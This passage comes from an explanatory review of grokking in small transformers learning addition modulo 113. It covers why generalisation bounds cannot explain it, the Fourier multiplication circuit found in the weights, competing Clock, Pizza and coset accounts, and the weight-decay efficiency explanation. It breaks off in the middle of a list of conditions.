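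It could, but only to a negligible extent. Suppose that the test loss is at most the training loss plus a complexity term for the class. To be valid for the memorising network, the complexity term must be at least as large as the gap between that network's test loss and its training loss. The limit for the generalising network can then be lower than the memorising network's test loss by no more than the fall in training loss. That fall is tiny, since the training loss drops below 0.000001 long before the network generalises. (Bounds of this kind also need a cap on the loss, because cross-entropy has no upper limit.)

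We could also shrink the hypothesis class to only the functions that training finds, since many settings of the weights would never result from training. But if this smaller class still includes the network at epoch 1,400, the same proof applies. To avoid this, we would have to restrict the class further, for example to networks that have trained for 14,000 epochs.

Restricting a bound to the functions that training finds might still not be enough. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed examples in which gradient descent, the basic training method, always finds a function with a test error below some small $\varepsilon$. Even when they applied uniform convergence only to those functions, the resulting guarantee was worse than $1 - \varepsilon$, or nearly 100%. Valle-Pérez and Louis explain that this happens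 because such a bound cannot account for how the learned function depends on its particular training sample. The bound has to cover each function on other samples too.

This result covers only "two-sided" bounds, which limit the gap between training error and true error in both directions, and only specially constructed data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, as it does in the running example. A class-wide bound on networks late in training therefore remains possible in principle, but it would first require showing that training with weight decay reliably moves away from memorising networks, which is most of what an explanation of grokking has to show anyway.

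The proof also does not apply to a bound that uses something that differs between the two networks, such as their weights. Researchers have tried norms and margins, as in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), and measures of the learned network's complexity, as in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024). Nor does the proof apply to a bound that depends on the training procedure. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that a linear model with weight decay overfits early, generalises poorly for a long time and eventually reaches an arbitrarily small error.

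A useful quantity must fall outside the proof's scope, but that is not enough, because it can still change in the wrong direction. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, preprocessing the MNIST images of handwritten digits roughly halved the test error of a linear method but raised the norm of its solution from about 220 to 390.

Some bounds based on the training procedure have a similar problem. Hardt, Recht and Singer derived a bound from stability, which is how much the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. Their bound weakens as the number of training steps grows. At epoch 1,400, any valid bound must be at least as high as the memorising network's error. If the bound only grows with the number of steps, it is still at least that high at epoch 14,000, so it is as uninformative about the final network as a class-wide bound.

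### Uninformative bounds are not false

Grokking is consistent with all of these theorems. A theorem that limits the error to 107% holds whether the error is 69% or zero. It would be false only if the error exceeded the limit on more than the permitted share of samples.

A defender of the theory can further object that upper bounds were never meant as forecasts, since they have to allow for the worst case. The theory also answers the important question of when a class of classifiers is learnable, meaning that some algorithm can learn it from enough data, whatever the distribution. This is possible only if uniform convergence holds, which requires a finite VC dimension.

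This is a valid defence of the theorems, but *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) replies that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution. The running example involves one addition table, one architecture and one training procedure, so whether the same class could be learned under every other distribution has little bearing on why this network generalises.

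The objection would be stronger if the only complaint were that the bounds are too high. A loose bound can still help to explain a change. If a bound fell from 90% to 20% while the true error fell from 69% to nearly zero, it would be a poor estimate but good evidence about what had changed. Valle-Pérez and Louis judge bounds partly by whether they follow the true error when the data, architecture or training method changes. They credit the VC bound with rigour, but find that it doesn't correctly follow the effects of the data or the architecture. For grokking, it can't follow the error at all, because nothing in its formula changes between the two epochs.

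### What grokking adds to the older puzzle

Researchers knew before grokking was discovered that networks with far more parameters than examples can generalise, and that class-wide bounds do not explain why. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) describes grokking as a new puzzle for the study of generalisation, but Wilson leaves it aside because researchers don't usually treat it as inconsistent with the theory of generalisation. They can both be right, because grokking is consistent with the theorems but makes the older problem harder in two ways.

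In the random-label experiments, the network that generalises and the one that doesn't are trained on different labels. A bound could therefore distinguish them using the data, for instance by measuring how well the labels fit the structure of the images. In grokking, the labels are also the same at both epochs, so even a complexity term that used every detail of the labelled training set, but not the learned weights or the length of training, would have the same value at both.

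The other difference is how the bad function arises. It was always possible to construct a network that fits the training data and fails elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues point out that one can do this by training on the correct training labels together with random labels for the test data. A class-wide bound has to cover that network too. But a defender of the bound could call the network artificial and argue that only functions normal training can reach should count. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* calls the size of this smaller set the effective capacity.

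In a grokking run, normal training on correct labels produces a function that generalises badly by epoch 1,400, without anyone having to construct it. Further training replaces it with one that generalises well, and the network gets every training example right throughout the change. To distinguish the two functions, a theory has to take account of how long the network has trained or what its weights compute.

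## What algorithm does the network learn during the delay?

By epoch 14,000, the network that learned addition modulo 113 computes each sum by adding angles. Nanda and colleagues worked out this method from the weights and named it Fourier multiplication. They found that the network learns most of this method thousands of epochs before test accuracy rises.

### Fourier multiplication

A clock adds modulo 12. Three hours after 11 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because turning the hand by 11/12 and then by 3/12 of a circle leaves it at 2/12. We can add modulo 113 in the same way by placing the numbers 0 to 112 at equal distances around a circle. The frequency $k$ sets their order, because adding 1 moves $k/113$ of a turn around the circle. At frequency 14, for example, the number 1 is at 14/113 of a turn and the number 2 is at 28/113. Because 113 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 112 gives each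 number its own position. Frequencies $k$ and $113-k$ give mirror-image arrangements, which leaves 56 different ones.

With $w = 2\pi k/113$, the algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for $b$. It does this for a few frequencies at once.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these coordinates into those of the sum, using the identities
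$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer $c$ the score
$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$
Here $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed weights, so this step needs only a weighted sum. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.
4. The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies to get the logit of $c$.

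Take 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 is at 22/113 of a turn (14 × 50 = 700, which is 22 more than a multiple of 113), and 80 is at 103/113. Together they make 125/113, or one full turn and 12/113, which is the position of 17. In coordinates, step 2 gives

$$\cos(w \cdot 130) \approx 0.341 \times 0.849 - 0.940 \times (-0.528) \approx 0.786$$

and a sine of about 0.619.

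The right answer then scores 1, but 9 and 25 are each one place away from 17 on this circle and score $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.9985$, a gap of about 0.0015. Every other single frequency has the same gap, with different numbers as the neighbours. The network would still give the right answer, but it would have to multiply the scores by about 9,700 to get a lead of 15, which is roughly its lead at the end of training.

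The network in the running example uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally, the right answer and its nearest neighbours on the frequency-14 circle score as follows.

| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 or 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |
| 9 or 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |

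Among all 113 candidates, the runners-up are now 1 and 33, and the right answer's lead over them has grown from 0.0015 to 2.41. Multiplying each score by about 6 raises that lead to 15. The real network doesn't weight its frequencies quite equally, but its waves still all peak together at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else.

Step 2 is the hard step for a network because it requires products, and most of a network's operations are sums. Attention can compute some of these products, because each head multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight. In this network, two of the four heads multiply a wave in the attention weight by a wave of the same frequency in the information, one head at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads mainly amplify all five frequencies and pass them on.

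The neurons have to produce the remaining products. Each neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. If a neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, cutting off the negative part creates new waves, including one that depends on $a+b$. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the neurons receive randomly shifted waves and the output weights contain matching waves, the unwanted terms average out and the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

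### Evidence from the weights

A network could get every sum right by another method, so Nanda and colleagues checked the steps separately. The embedding has substantial weight at only six of the 56 frequencies, and later layers use five of them significantly.

The matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits is very close to rank 10, meaning that it uses little more than ten independent combinations of neurons, out of a possible 113. The ten directions are a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The part of the matrix outside these directions has less than 0.55% of its norm. Along each direction, the neurons' output is close to a multiple of $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$, which explains between 93% and 98% of its variance.

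For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explain more than 85% of the neuron's variance. A sum of five terms of the form $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, each with one fitted coefficient, explains 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million logits for all input pairs $(a,b)$ and candidate answers $c$.

A good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on these waves. To test that, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the test loss again:

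- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly.
- Removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007.
- Replacing the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas raised it by only 3%.
- Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised it to 5.27, which is worse than spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers (4.7).

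The 70% improvement came only from the network becoming more confident in answers it already had right, since even one wrong answer in the whole table would make the average loss far higher than either figure. Still, if the unexplained 5% of the logits contained a second method that the network needed, removing it should have made the loss worse.

### The circuit forms before test accuracy rises

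Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They wrote the logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$ and defined two measures.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the Fourier circuit would do on its own. Excluded loss does the reverse. It removes the key frequencies and keeps the rest, and uses only the training pairs, so it measures how well the network could still do from memory. (A lookup table has no reason to favour these five frequencies, so removing them should hardly affect it.)

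The two measures divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops sharply |

During circuit formation, test loss stays flat but excluded loss rises, which means that the network relies less and less on memorisation and more on the Fourier circuit to answer the training examples. The sum of the squared weights falls at the same time, which suggests that weight decay drives the change.

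The network keeps failing on held-back pairs because the memorised part still adds noise to their logits. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved before the unfiltered network had generalised. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the memorised part, the sum of squared weights drops sharply, and test accuracy jumps. The network has therefore found the rule before the jump.

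The other four runs went through the same three phases, although circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. Both measures are limited because they depend on the key frequencies, which differ from run to run and are known only after training. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version that avoids this problem by calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest. But neither version can predict when the jump will come.

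### Do networks learn the same algorithm for other groups?

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with more training data, with two layers and with the moduli 53 and 109. Every model that generalised after training with weight decay used some form of Fourier multiplication. These models are all similar to the original network, so they are weak evidence that the algorithm is universal.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied other groups in *A Toy Model of Universality*. A group is a set with an operation that can always be undone, such as addition modulo 113, multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo a prime, or applying one permutation after another. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. The algorithm they describe multiplies $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$ and scores each candidate $c$ by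 the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so Fourier multiplication is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks without attention on seven groups and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. Training on permutations of five objects also went through the three phases, and test accuracy again jumped during cleanup. But in 50 runs that differed only in their random starting point, the networks learned different representations, and different numbers of them. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a family of circuits, but which members a given network learns is largely arbitrary.

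Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture on permutations of five and six objects but found instead that the neurons sort permutations into cosets, sets such as "all permutations that send 1 to 5". In one of their examples, the two inputs to a neuron cancel if and only if the combined permutation belongs to that set. If they don't cancel, the answer is not in the set, and enough such neurons together leave only one possible answer. Over 99% of the neurons in 228 trained networks showed some clustering by coset, and in most of them the clustering was almost perfect.

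Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the very simple case of whether a permutation is even or odd. They also proved that a network which counts shared cosets produces logits that correlate with the traces, so a good fit between logits and traces is consistent with either algorithm. In one of their experiments, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes a neuron respond whenever its inputs fail to cancel, lowered the loss. This result favours the coset account, which predicts it, over the matrix account, which does not.

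### Clock or Pizza?

The same difficulty arises for modular addition itself. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two ways of carrying out step 2. They call Nanda and colleagues' version the Clock. In the other, the Pizza, the network takes the point halfway between $a$ and $b$, inside the circle, instead of adding their angles. The line from the centre through this midpoint is at half the angle of the sum, so it still identifies the answer. The network then needs to double the angle, which it can do without multiplication because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values.

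The drawback is that the midpoint is near the centre when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, and the score shrinks with it:

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \cdot \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

For 50 + 80 at frequency 14, the extra factor is about 0.63. The factor is close to zero when the two points are nearly opposite, so the network needs its other frequencies. In one Pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single frequency and 91.4% with three.

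Zhong and colleagues could change which algorithm a network learned by changing how much its attention weights could vary. Networks with fixed, uniform attention learned the Pizza, while those with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock. Wider networks needed more variable attention to learn the Clock. Many runs matched neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had embeddings that passed the test for circles, although the test is strict and an embedding that mixes several circles could fail it.

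Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the difference between Clock and Pizza networks is not real, because the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They looked at all the neurons of one frequency together, in hundreds of trained networks. With either kind of attention, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, as expected for the Pizza. They found the same disc in a supposed Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

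This is strong evidence about the inputs to the neurons, but their networks trained on 90% of the table with very weak weight decay, conditions far from those of the running example. The logits can also look different from what a disc suggests. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies Zhong and colleagues' measure of how little the right answer's logit depends on $a-b$ to networks that add modulo 31. These networks all scored between 0.976 and 0.990. Zhong and colleagues count networks below 0.6 as Pizzas, and their own Clock network scored 0.85. The same paper warns against judging by fit alone, since the Clock's cosine terms explain 81% of the variance even in artificial logits made with the Pizza formula.

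So we can be more confident that the running example uses waves of a few frequencies and gives the highest logit to $a+b$ than about how it carries out step 2. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same products of sines and cosines in a very different model, which receives two numbers as images and generates an image of their sum.

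### How many frequencies do networks use?

The network in the running example uses five frequencies, and the four other runs with the same set-up use three or four. Across all the variants that Nanda and colleagues tested, the number ranges from two to nine.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) explains why so few are enough. It compares the network's method with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, five of the numbers from 0 to 14 leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and only one of those five, 11, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5.

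A prime such as 113 can't be split up like this, but frequencies can do roughly the same job. At frequency 14, the candidates with high scores for 50 + 80 are 17 and its neighbours on the circle, which are spaced 8 apart in both directions (9 and 25, then 1 and 33, and so on). McCracken and colleagues call such a neighbourhood an approximate coset. Frequency 35 has different neighbourhoods and gives 9 and 25 very low scores, and frequency 52 does the same for 1 and 33. Since ordinary cosets are a special case, they argue that the Clock, the Pizza and Stander and colleagues' permutation circuits are all versions of one abstract algorithm. This unifies the results by leaving out how each network does the calculation, which is what the other papers disagree about.

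Their theorem assumes that a network adds up $m$ cosine waves with randomly chosen frequencies. The right answer then beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a lead above 0.4. Doubling the modulus raises the requirement by only about 0.6. The number of frequencies that they counted in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

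Other networks use every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues confirm earlier findings that this happens in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, and they show that adding either an embedding or a second layer reduces the number to a handful. They don't know why. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron in a 512-neuron network that adds modulo 23 uses a single frequency, and together the neurons use all 11 available. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes the same even spread in a more general version of the task, but its networks trained on every pair, leaving none to test generalisation.

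Even the rule of one frequency per neuron has exceptions. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency. This extreme case doesn't conflict with the pattern in networks with hundreds of neurons.

The disagreement matters for the idea that training favours compact solutions. If compact means having few components, the five-frequency network is compact and the one that needs all 56 frequencies is not, even though both follow a rule that works for every pair. The number of frequencies depends heavily on the architecture, so it can't serve as a general measure of compactness.

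## Why would training replace memorisation with a more compact algorithm?

By epoch 1,400, the network that learned addition modulo 113 already answers every training pair correctly, so training accuracy can't explain why it later switches to another method. In an appendix to their paper, Nanda and colleagues suggest that it switches because Fourier multiplication fits the training data with smaller weights than memorisation does. They present this as speculation and call the evidence "only suggestive". Nanda and Lieberum (2022) give a fuller version of the argument in an earlier blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*.

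### The argument

1. Both a memorised table and a general algorithm fit the training data.
2. The cost of memorising grows with the number of training examples, because each new example is another answer to store.
3. The cost of the general algorithm stays the same. Fourier multiplication needs the same few circles for 1,000 training pairs as for 10,000.
4. Regularisation, here weight decay, makes training favour the cheaper solution.
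5. So beyond some number of examples the general algorithm is cheaper, and training ends up there.

Nanda and colleagues call the compact algorithm "simpler", meaning that it reaches the same training loss with smaller weights, not that it is a shorter program. The comparison has to be made at equal loss because a network with perfect accuracy can always lower its loss by enlarging its weights, so neither memorisation nor the compact algorithm has a fixed weight size.

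The weakest premise is that memorising requires a more complex solution with every added example. It is plausible, but Nanda and Lieberum admit that they don't understand how networks memorise.

The argument also needs a reason why memorisation comes first. Nanda and Lieberum argue that a general circuit has several parts that are useful only together. Placing the numbers on circles doesn't help until the neurons can combine the coordinates and the output matrices can turn the result into scores. Early in training, improving one part therefore lowers the loss only slightly, so gradient descent improves each part slowly. As the parts improve, they make each other more useful, and the circuit develops faster. They assume that memorisation doesn't depend on several parts developing together, so it can happen sooner.

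On this account, grokking should occur only with a moderate amount of data. If there is very little data, a memorised solution remains more compact than the general algorithm, so the network never generalises. The network learns the general algorithm straight away when there is so much data that memorising it would be far less compact.

The penalty in Nanda and colleagues' argument depends on the network's current weights, which class-wide bounds ignore, though they mention neither VC dimension nor Rademacher complexity. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) applies the same idea to the random-label experiments. It argues that a network that could memorise random labels may still generalise on real ones because, with weight decay and enough data, the general solution is more efficient.

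### How the balance shifts

We can treat weight decay as a penalty added to the loss. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay. Cross-entropy rewards larger logits and the penalty charges for the larger weights that produce them.

Suppose the right answer's logit is $m$ higher than that of its only rival, and that each unit increase in $m$ adds $c$ to the squared norm of the weights. Each unit then adds $\lambda c/2$ to the penalty, while the loss falls at a rate of about $e^{-m}$ per unit. The weights stop growing when these two rates are equal. If this happens at $m = 5$, the training loss settles at about 0.0067. A solution that needs half as much squared norm per unit settles at $m \approx 5.7$, with a loss of about 0.0034. This accounts for the slightly lower training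 loss after grokking.

The network can move gradually from memorisation to the compact algorithm, because mixtures of the two also fit the training data. A reader's comment under Nanda and Lieberum's post illustrates this with a simple model that has 100 training examples, all with the target output 1. Each example has a private weight that affects no other example, and one shared weight affects them all. The output is the private weight plus the shared one, so any combination that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. A new example has no trained private weight, so its output is just the shared weight.

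| Each private weight | Shared weight | Sum of squared weights | Output on training examples | Output on a new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

The weight penalty falls with each row of the table, while the model still fits the training data perfectly. If any output above 0.5 counts as correct, test accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% halfway down, although the weights change smoothly. With 1,000 examples, the penalty would be 1,000 for pure memorisation and still 1 for the shared weight alone.

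Another reader objected that training should not strengthen a general circuit that is still too weak to replace any memorised answers, because strengthening it would add weight and shrinking the memorised part would raise the loss. In the simple model, however, even a weak general circuit lets the memorised part shrink. Raising the shared weight from 0 to 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the sum of squares, and it allows all 100 private weights to fall by 0.01, which reduces the sum by 1.99. For the real network, Nanda pointed to the steady rise in excluded loss, which shows a growing reliance on the general circuit. He suspected that the memorised part shrinks at the same time, but had not investigated enough to be confident.

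The simple model also exposes a gap in the argument. AdamW was expected to memorise first and move to the shared weight later, but this prediction was withdrawn after a simulation showed no late shift. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its typical past size, so with full-batch training it updated the shared weight just like the private ones. The running example also uses full-batch AdamW, so we can't assume that its training minimises the sum of squares.

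The measurements are more encouraging, because the sum of squared weights also falls during circuit formation outside the running example. Chughtai and colleagues found that in a network trained on another group, the sum peaked when memorisation ended, at about epoch 2,200, and then fell for about 85,000 epochs before test accuracy rose.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) proves that under gradient flow with a small weight decay $\lambda$, training first fits the data almost as if there were no decay. After a time of order $1/\lambda$, it begins to drift slowly among solutions that fit the data, towards those with a smaller norm. Gradient flow is a simpler, idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

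Prieto and colleagues agree that generalisation cannot happen until scaling up the weights no longer lowers the total of loss and penalty. But they think weight decay helps mainly by preventing this scaling and the rounding errors it causes, which obstruct further learning. In their view, the falling norm may be partly a side effect.

### Experiments with the amount of data

Nanda and colleagues varied the modulus and the share of the table used for training. The modulus matters because the table has p² entries for modulus p.

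| Modulus | Share used for training | Training pairs (about) | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 10% or 20% | 1,280 or 2,550 | 1 | No generalisation in 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30% to 50% | 3,830 to 6,380 | 1 | Grokking |
| 113 | 60% to 90% | 7,660 to 11,490 | 1 | Generalises at once |
| 53 | 30% | 840 | 1 | Never generalises |
| 53 | 30% | 840 | 5 | Grokking |
| 401 | 5% or 10% | 8,040 or 16,080 | 1 | Never generalises |
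| 401 | 20% | 32,160 | 1 | Generalises at once |
| 401 | 30% | 48,240 | 0.3 to 8 | Generalises at once |

The results for modulus 113 follow the predicted pattern. Training loss fell equally fast whatever share of the data was used for training, but networks trained on less data took longer to generalise.

The failures at 10% and 20% are harder to interpret, because memorising may be the more compact solution there, or 40,000 epochs may have been too few. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained five wider one-layer transformers on 20% of the table for modulus 97 (1,882 pairs), with the same learning rate and weight decay. All five reached 99% test accuracy, after between 32,000 and 80,000 steps, but three would have counted as failures at 40,000.

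For modulus 53, Nanda and colleagues speculate that a table with fewer pairs can be memorised with smaller weights, so that only stronger weight decay favours the general algorithm. This doesn't quite follow from their argument. If one solution needs smaller weights than the other at every level of loss, weight decay of any strength favours that solution. The strength can change which solution is favoured only if the one with smaller weights depends on the level of loss. Alternatively, the general algorithm may already have been favoured at a weight decay of 1, and the stronger decay only helped the network reach it before training ended.

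The runs for modulus 401 show that the size of the general algorithm is constant only for a fixed modulus. A network with 16,080 training pairs never generalised, although 3,830 pairs were enough for modulus 113. This makes sense, since the larger task has 401 numbers to place on each circle and 401 answers to tell apart. If the network failed because memorising is more compact below a certain number of training pairs, that number is between 4 and 13 times higher for a modulus 3.5 times as large. Nanda and colleagues didn't test training shares between 10% and 20%, where we would expect grokking if the argument is right.

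Nanda and Lieberum also tested the prediction on adding five-digit numbers. When the network saw new examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. They then searched by hand for the amount of data at which the network switches from memorising to generalising, and found grokking just above it, with 700 examples. Those examples are a tiny share of the 10 billion possible pairs, so the network can't have generalised just by filling small gaps in a nearly complete table. Limiting the data also produced grokking on two other tasks, continuing a repeated sequence and picking out the one large number in a list.

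*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured how the time to generalise depends on the amount of data and the size of the network, using plain networks without attention on modular arithmetic. Using 41% more data halved the time, while doubling the width shortened it by a factor of only 1.2. The estimate for width is rough because it comes from only three widths. These results fit better with an explanation based on the difficulty of memorising than with one based on the number of parameters. But nobody has yet derived the boundary between memorising and generalising from the relative complexity of the two solutions, and the paper lists this as an open problem.

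### The strength of weight decay

Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking when they trained without weight decay. Excluded loss didn't rise either, which suggests that the general circuit never formed. But the division network that Power and colleagues trained without weight decay did generalise, though very late.

The paper is inconsistent about how the strength of weight decay affects grokking. It states that weaker decay makes grokking slower, but the same sentence gives about 3,000 epochs for a decay of 0.3, between 5,000 and 10,000 for a decay of 1, and 20,000 for a decay of 3, which would mean that weaker decay makes it faster. The caption of the figure that plots these runs matches the general statement: "Less aggressive weight decay leads to slower grokking."

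The first and last numbers have probably been swapped. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) proves that, for a form of gradient descent, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the regularisation. If this also holds roughly for AdamW, a delay of 5,000 to 10,000 epochs at a decay of 1 implies about 17,000 to 33,000 at 0.3 and 1,700 to 3,300 at 3. Both numbers fit these ranges if they are swapped back.

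Stronger weight decay helps only up to a point. Manir and Rupa found grokking only within a narrow range of decay strengths. Above that range, decay can prevent the network from fitting even the training data, because the loss and the penalty balance before the logits are large enough.

### Which kind of compactness matters?

Parameter norm is only one quantity that training can penalise. To test whether other forms of regularisation work too, Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with either dropout or an ℓ1 penalty. Dropout discourages the network from relying on any one neuron. The ℓ1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and usually produces solutions in which many weights are zero.

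All three runs at each dropout rate (20% and 50%) grokked, but no run with the ℓ1 penalty did at any of the three strengths tried (1, 10 and 100).

Nanda and colleagues speculate that Fourier multiplication needs computation to be spread across many neurons, which both weight decay and dropout encourage. Replacing one weight of 1 with ten weights of 0.1 cuts the sum of squares from 1 to 0.1 but leaves the sum of absolute values at 1, so an ℓ1 penalty does not encourage this spreading. An ℓ1 penalty also pushes weights to zero, which does not suit a wave such as $\cos(wa)$. The wave is a single component when we describe the embedding by its frequencies, but it needs a non-zero weight for all 113 numbers.

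If this is right, a solution has to be compact in the sense of having a small sum of squared weights, and having few non-zero weights doesn't help. The dropout runs are also evidence against the number of frequencies as the relevant measure of compactness. Those networks generalised even though they used five to nine frequencies, compared with two to five for networks with weight decay.

However, later experiments cast doubt on the ℓ1 result. Notsawo and colleagues trained a plain network without attention on 40% of the addition table for modulus 97. It grokked with weight decay, with an ℓ1 penalty, and with a penalty on the nuclear norm, which favours matrices with few independent directions. With the ℓ1 penalty, the sum of squared parameters rose while the network generalised, so a fall in that sum isn't necessary for grokking on modular addition.

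The different architecture or the strength of the penalty might explain the disagreement. The theorem of Notsawo and colleagues requires weak regularisation, because a strong penalty can stop the network from fitting the training data. The failure at strengths of 1, 10 and 100 is therefore weak evidence against ℓ1 penalties in general.

Some forms of compactness may be a result of generalising rather than a cause. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracked how many independent directions the weight matrices use. In all 45 runs of plain networks and in 28 of 29 transformers, this number began to fall only after test accuracy had started to rise. Forcing the matrices to have low rank didn't speed up grokking. By contrast, the sum of squared weights in the running example starts to fall about 8,000 epochs before test accuracy jumps, which is early enough to be part of the cause.

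### Selecting a solution is not the same as generalising

The argument so far explains why training ends with one solution and not another, but not why that solution is right about new data. Nanda makes this distinction in a reply under the blog post, where he says that training responds only to the training loss and perhaps to simplicity, so a network generalises only if generalising happens to be the more efficient way to fit the data.

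In the simple model with private and shared weights, the smallest solution predicts about 1 for every new example. This is correct only if new examples also have the target 1, but training would produce the same weights either way.

The preferred solution can also be wrong because the penalty uses the wrong measure of compactness. Suppose we want to find two numbers $x$ and $y$, and know only that $x + 2y = 2$. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is $x = 0.4$, $y = 0.8$. The one with the smallest sum of absolute values is $x = 0$, $y = 1$. Each is the most compact by its own measure, and we can't tell from the equation which is true.

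Notsawo and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem, with 100 unknown numbers, only five of them nonzero, and 30 measurements. With a weak ℓ1 penalty, training first fitted the measurements and found the true numbers much later, as in grokking. With weight decay alone, the test error also changed suddenly and late as the norm fell, but training then settled on a wrong solution that fitted the measurements. They call this "grokking without understanding".

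We know that the selected solution for addition modulo 113 generalises because Nanda and colleagues worked out what its weights compute, and the method is correct for every pair. We could not have concluded this from the small norm alone.

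## Does the efficiency explanation make predictions that come true?

Nanda and colleagues explained results they already had by suggesting that weight decay favours the general algorithm. Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a theory and used it to predict results nobody had yet seen. They tested four predictions in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, mainly on addition modulo 113. Their transformer had the same dimensions, learning rate and weight decay as the one in the running example.

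### Three ingredients

The theory compares circuits, which are mechanisms inside the network that turn inputs into logits. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits from the same parameter norm. If two circuits both fit the training data, training can lower the weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other, as in the simple model with private and shared weights.

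According to Varma and colleagues, a network groks if three conditions hold:

1. Both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can fit the training data.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
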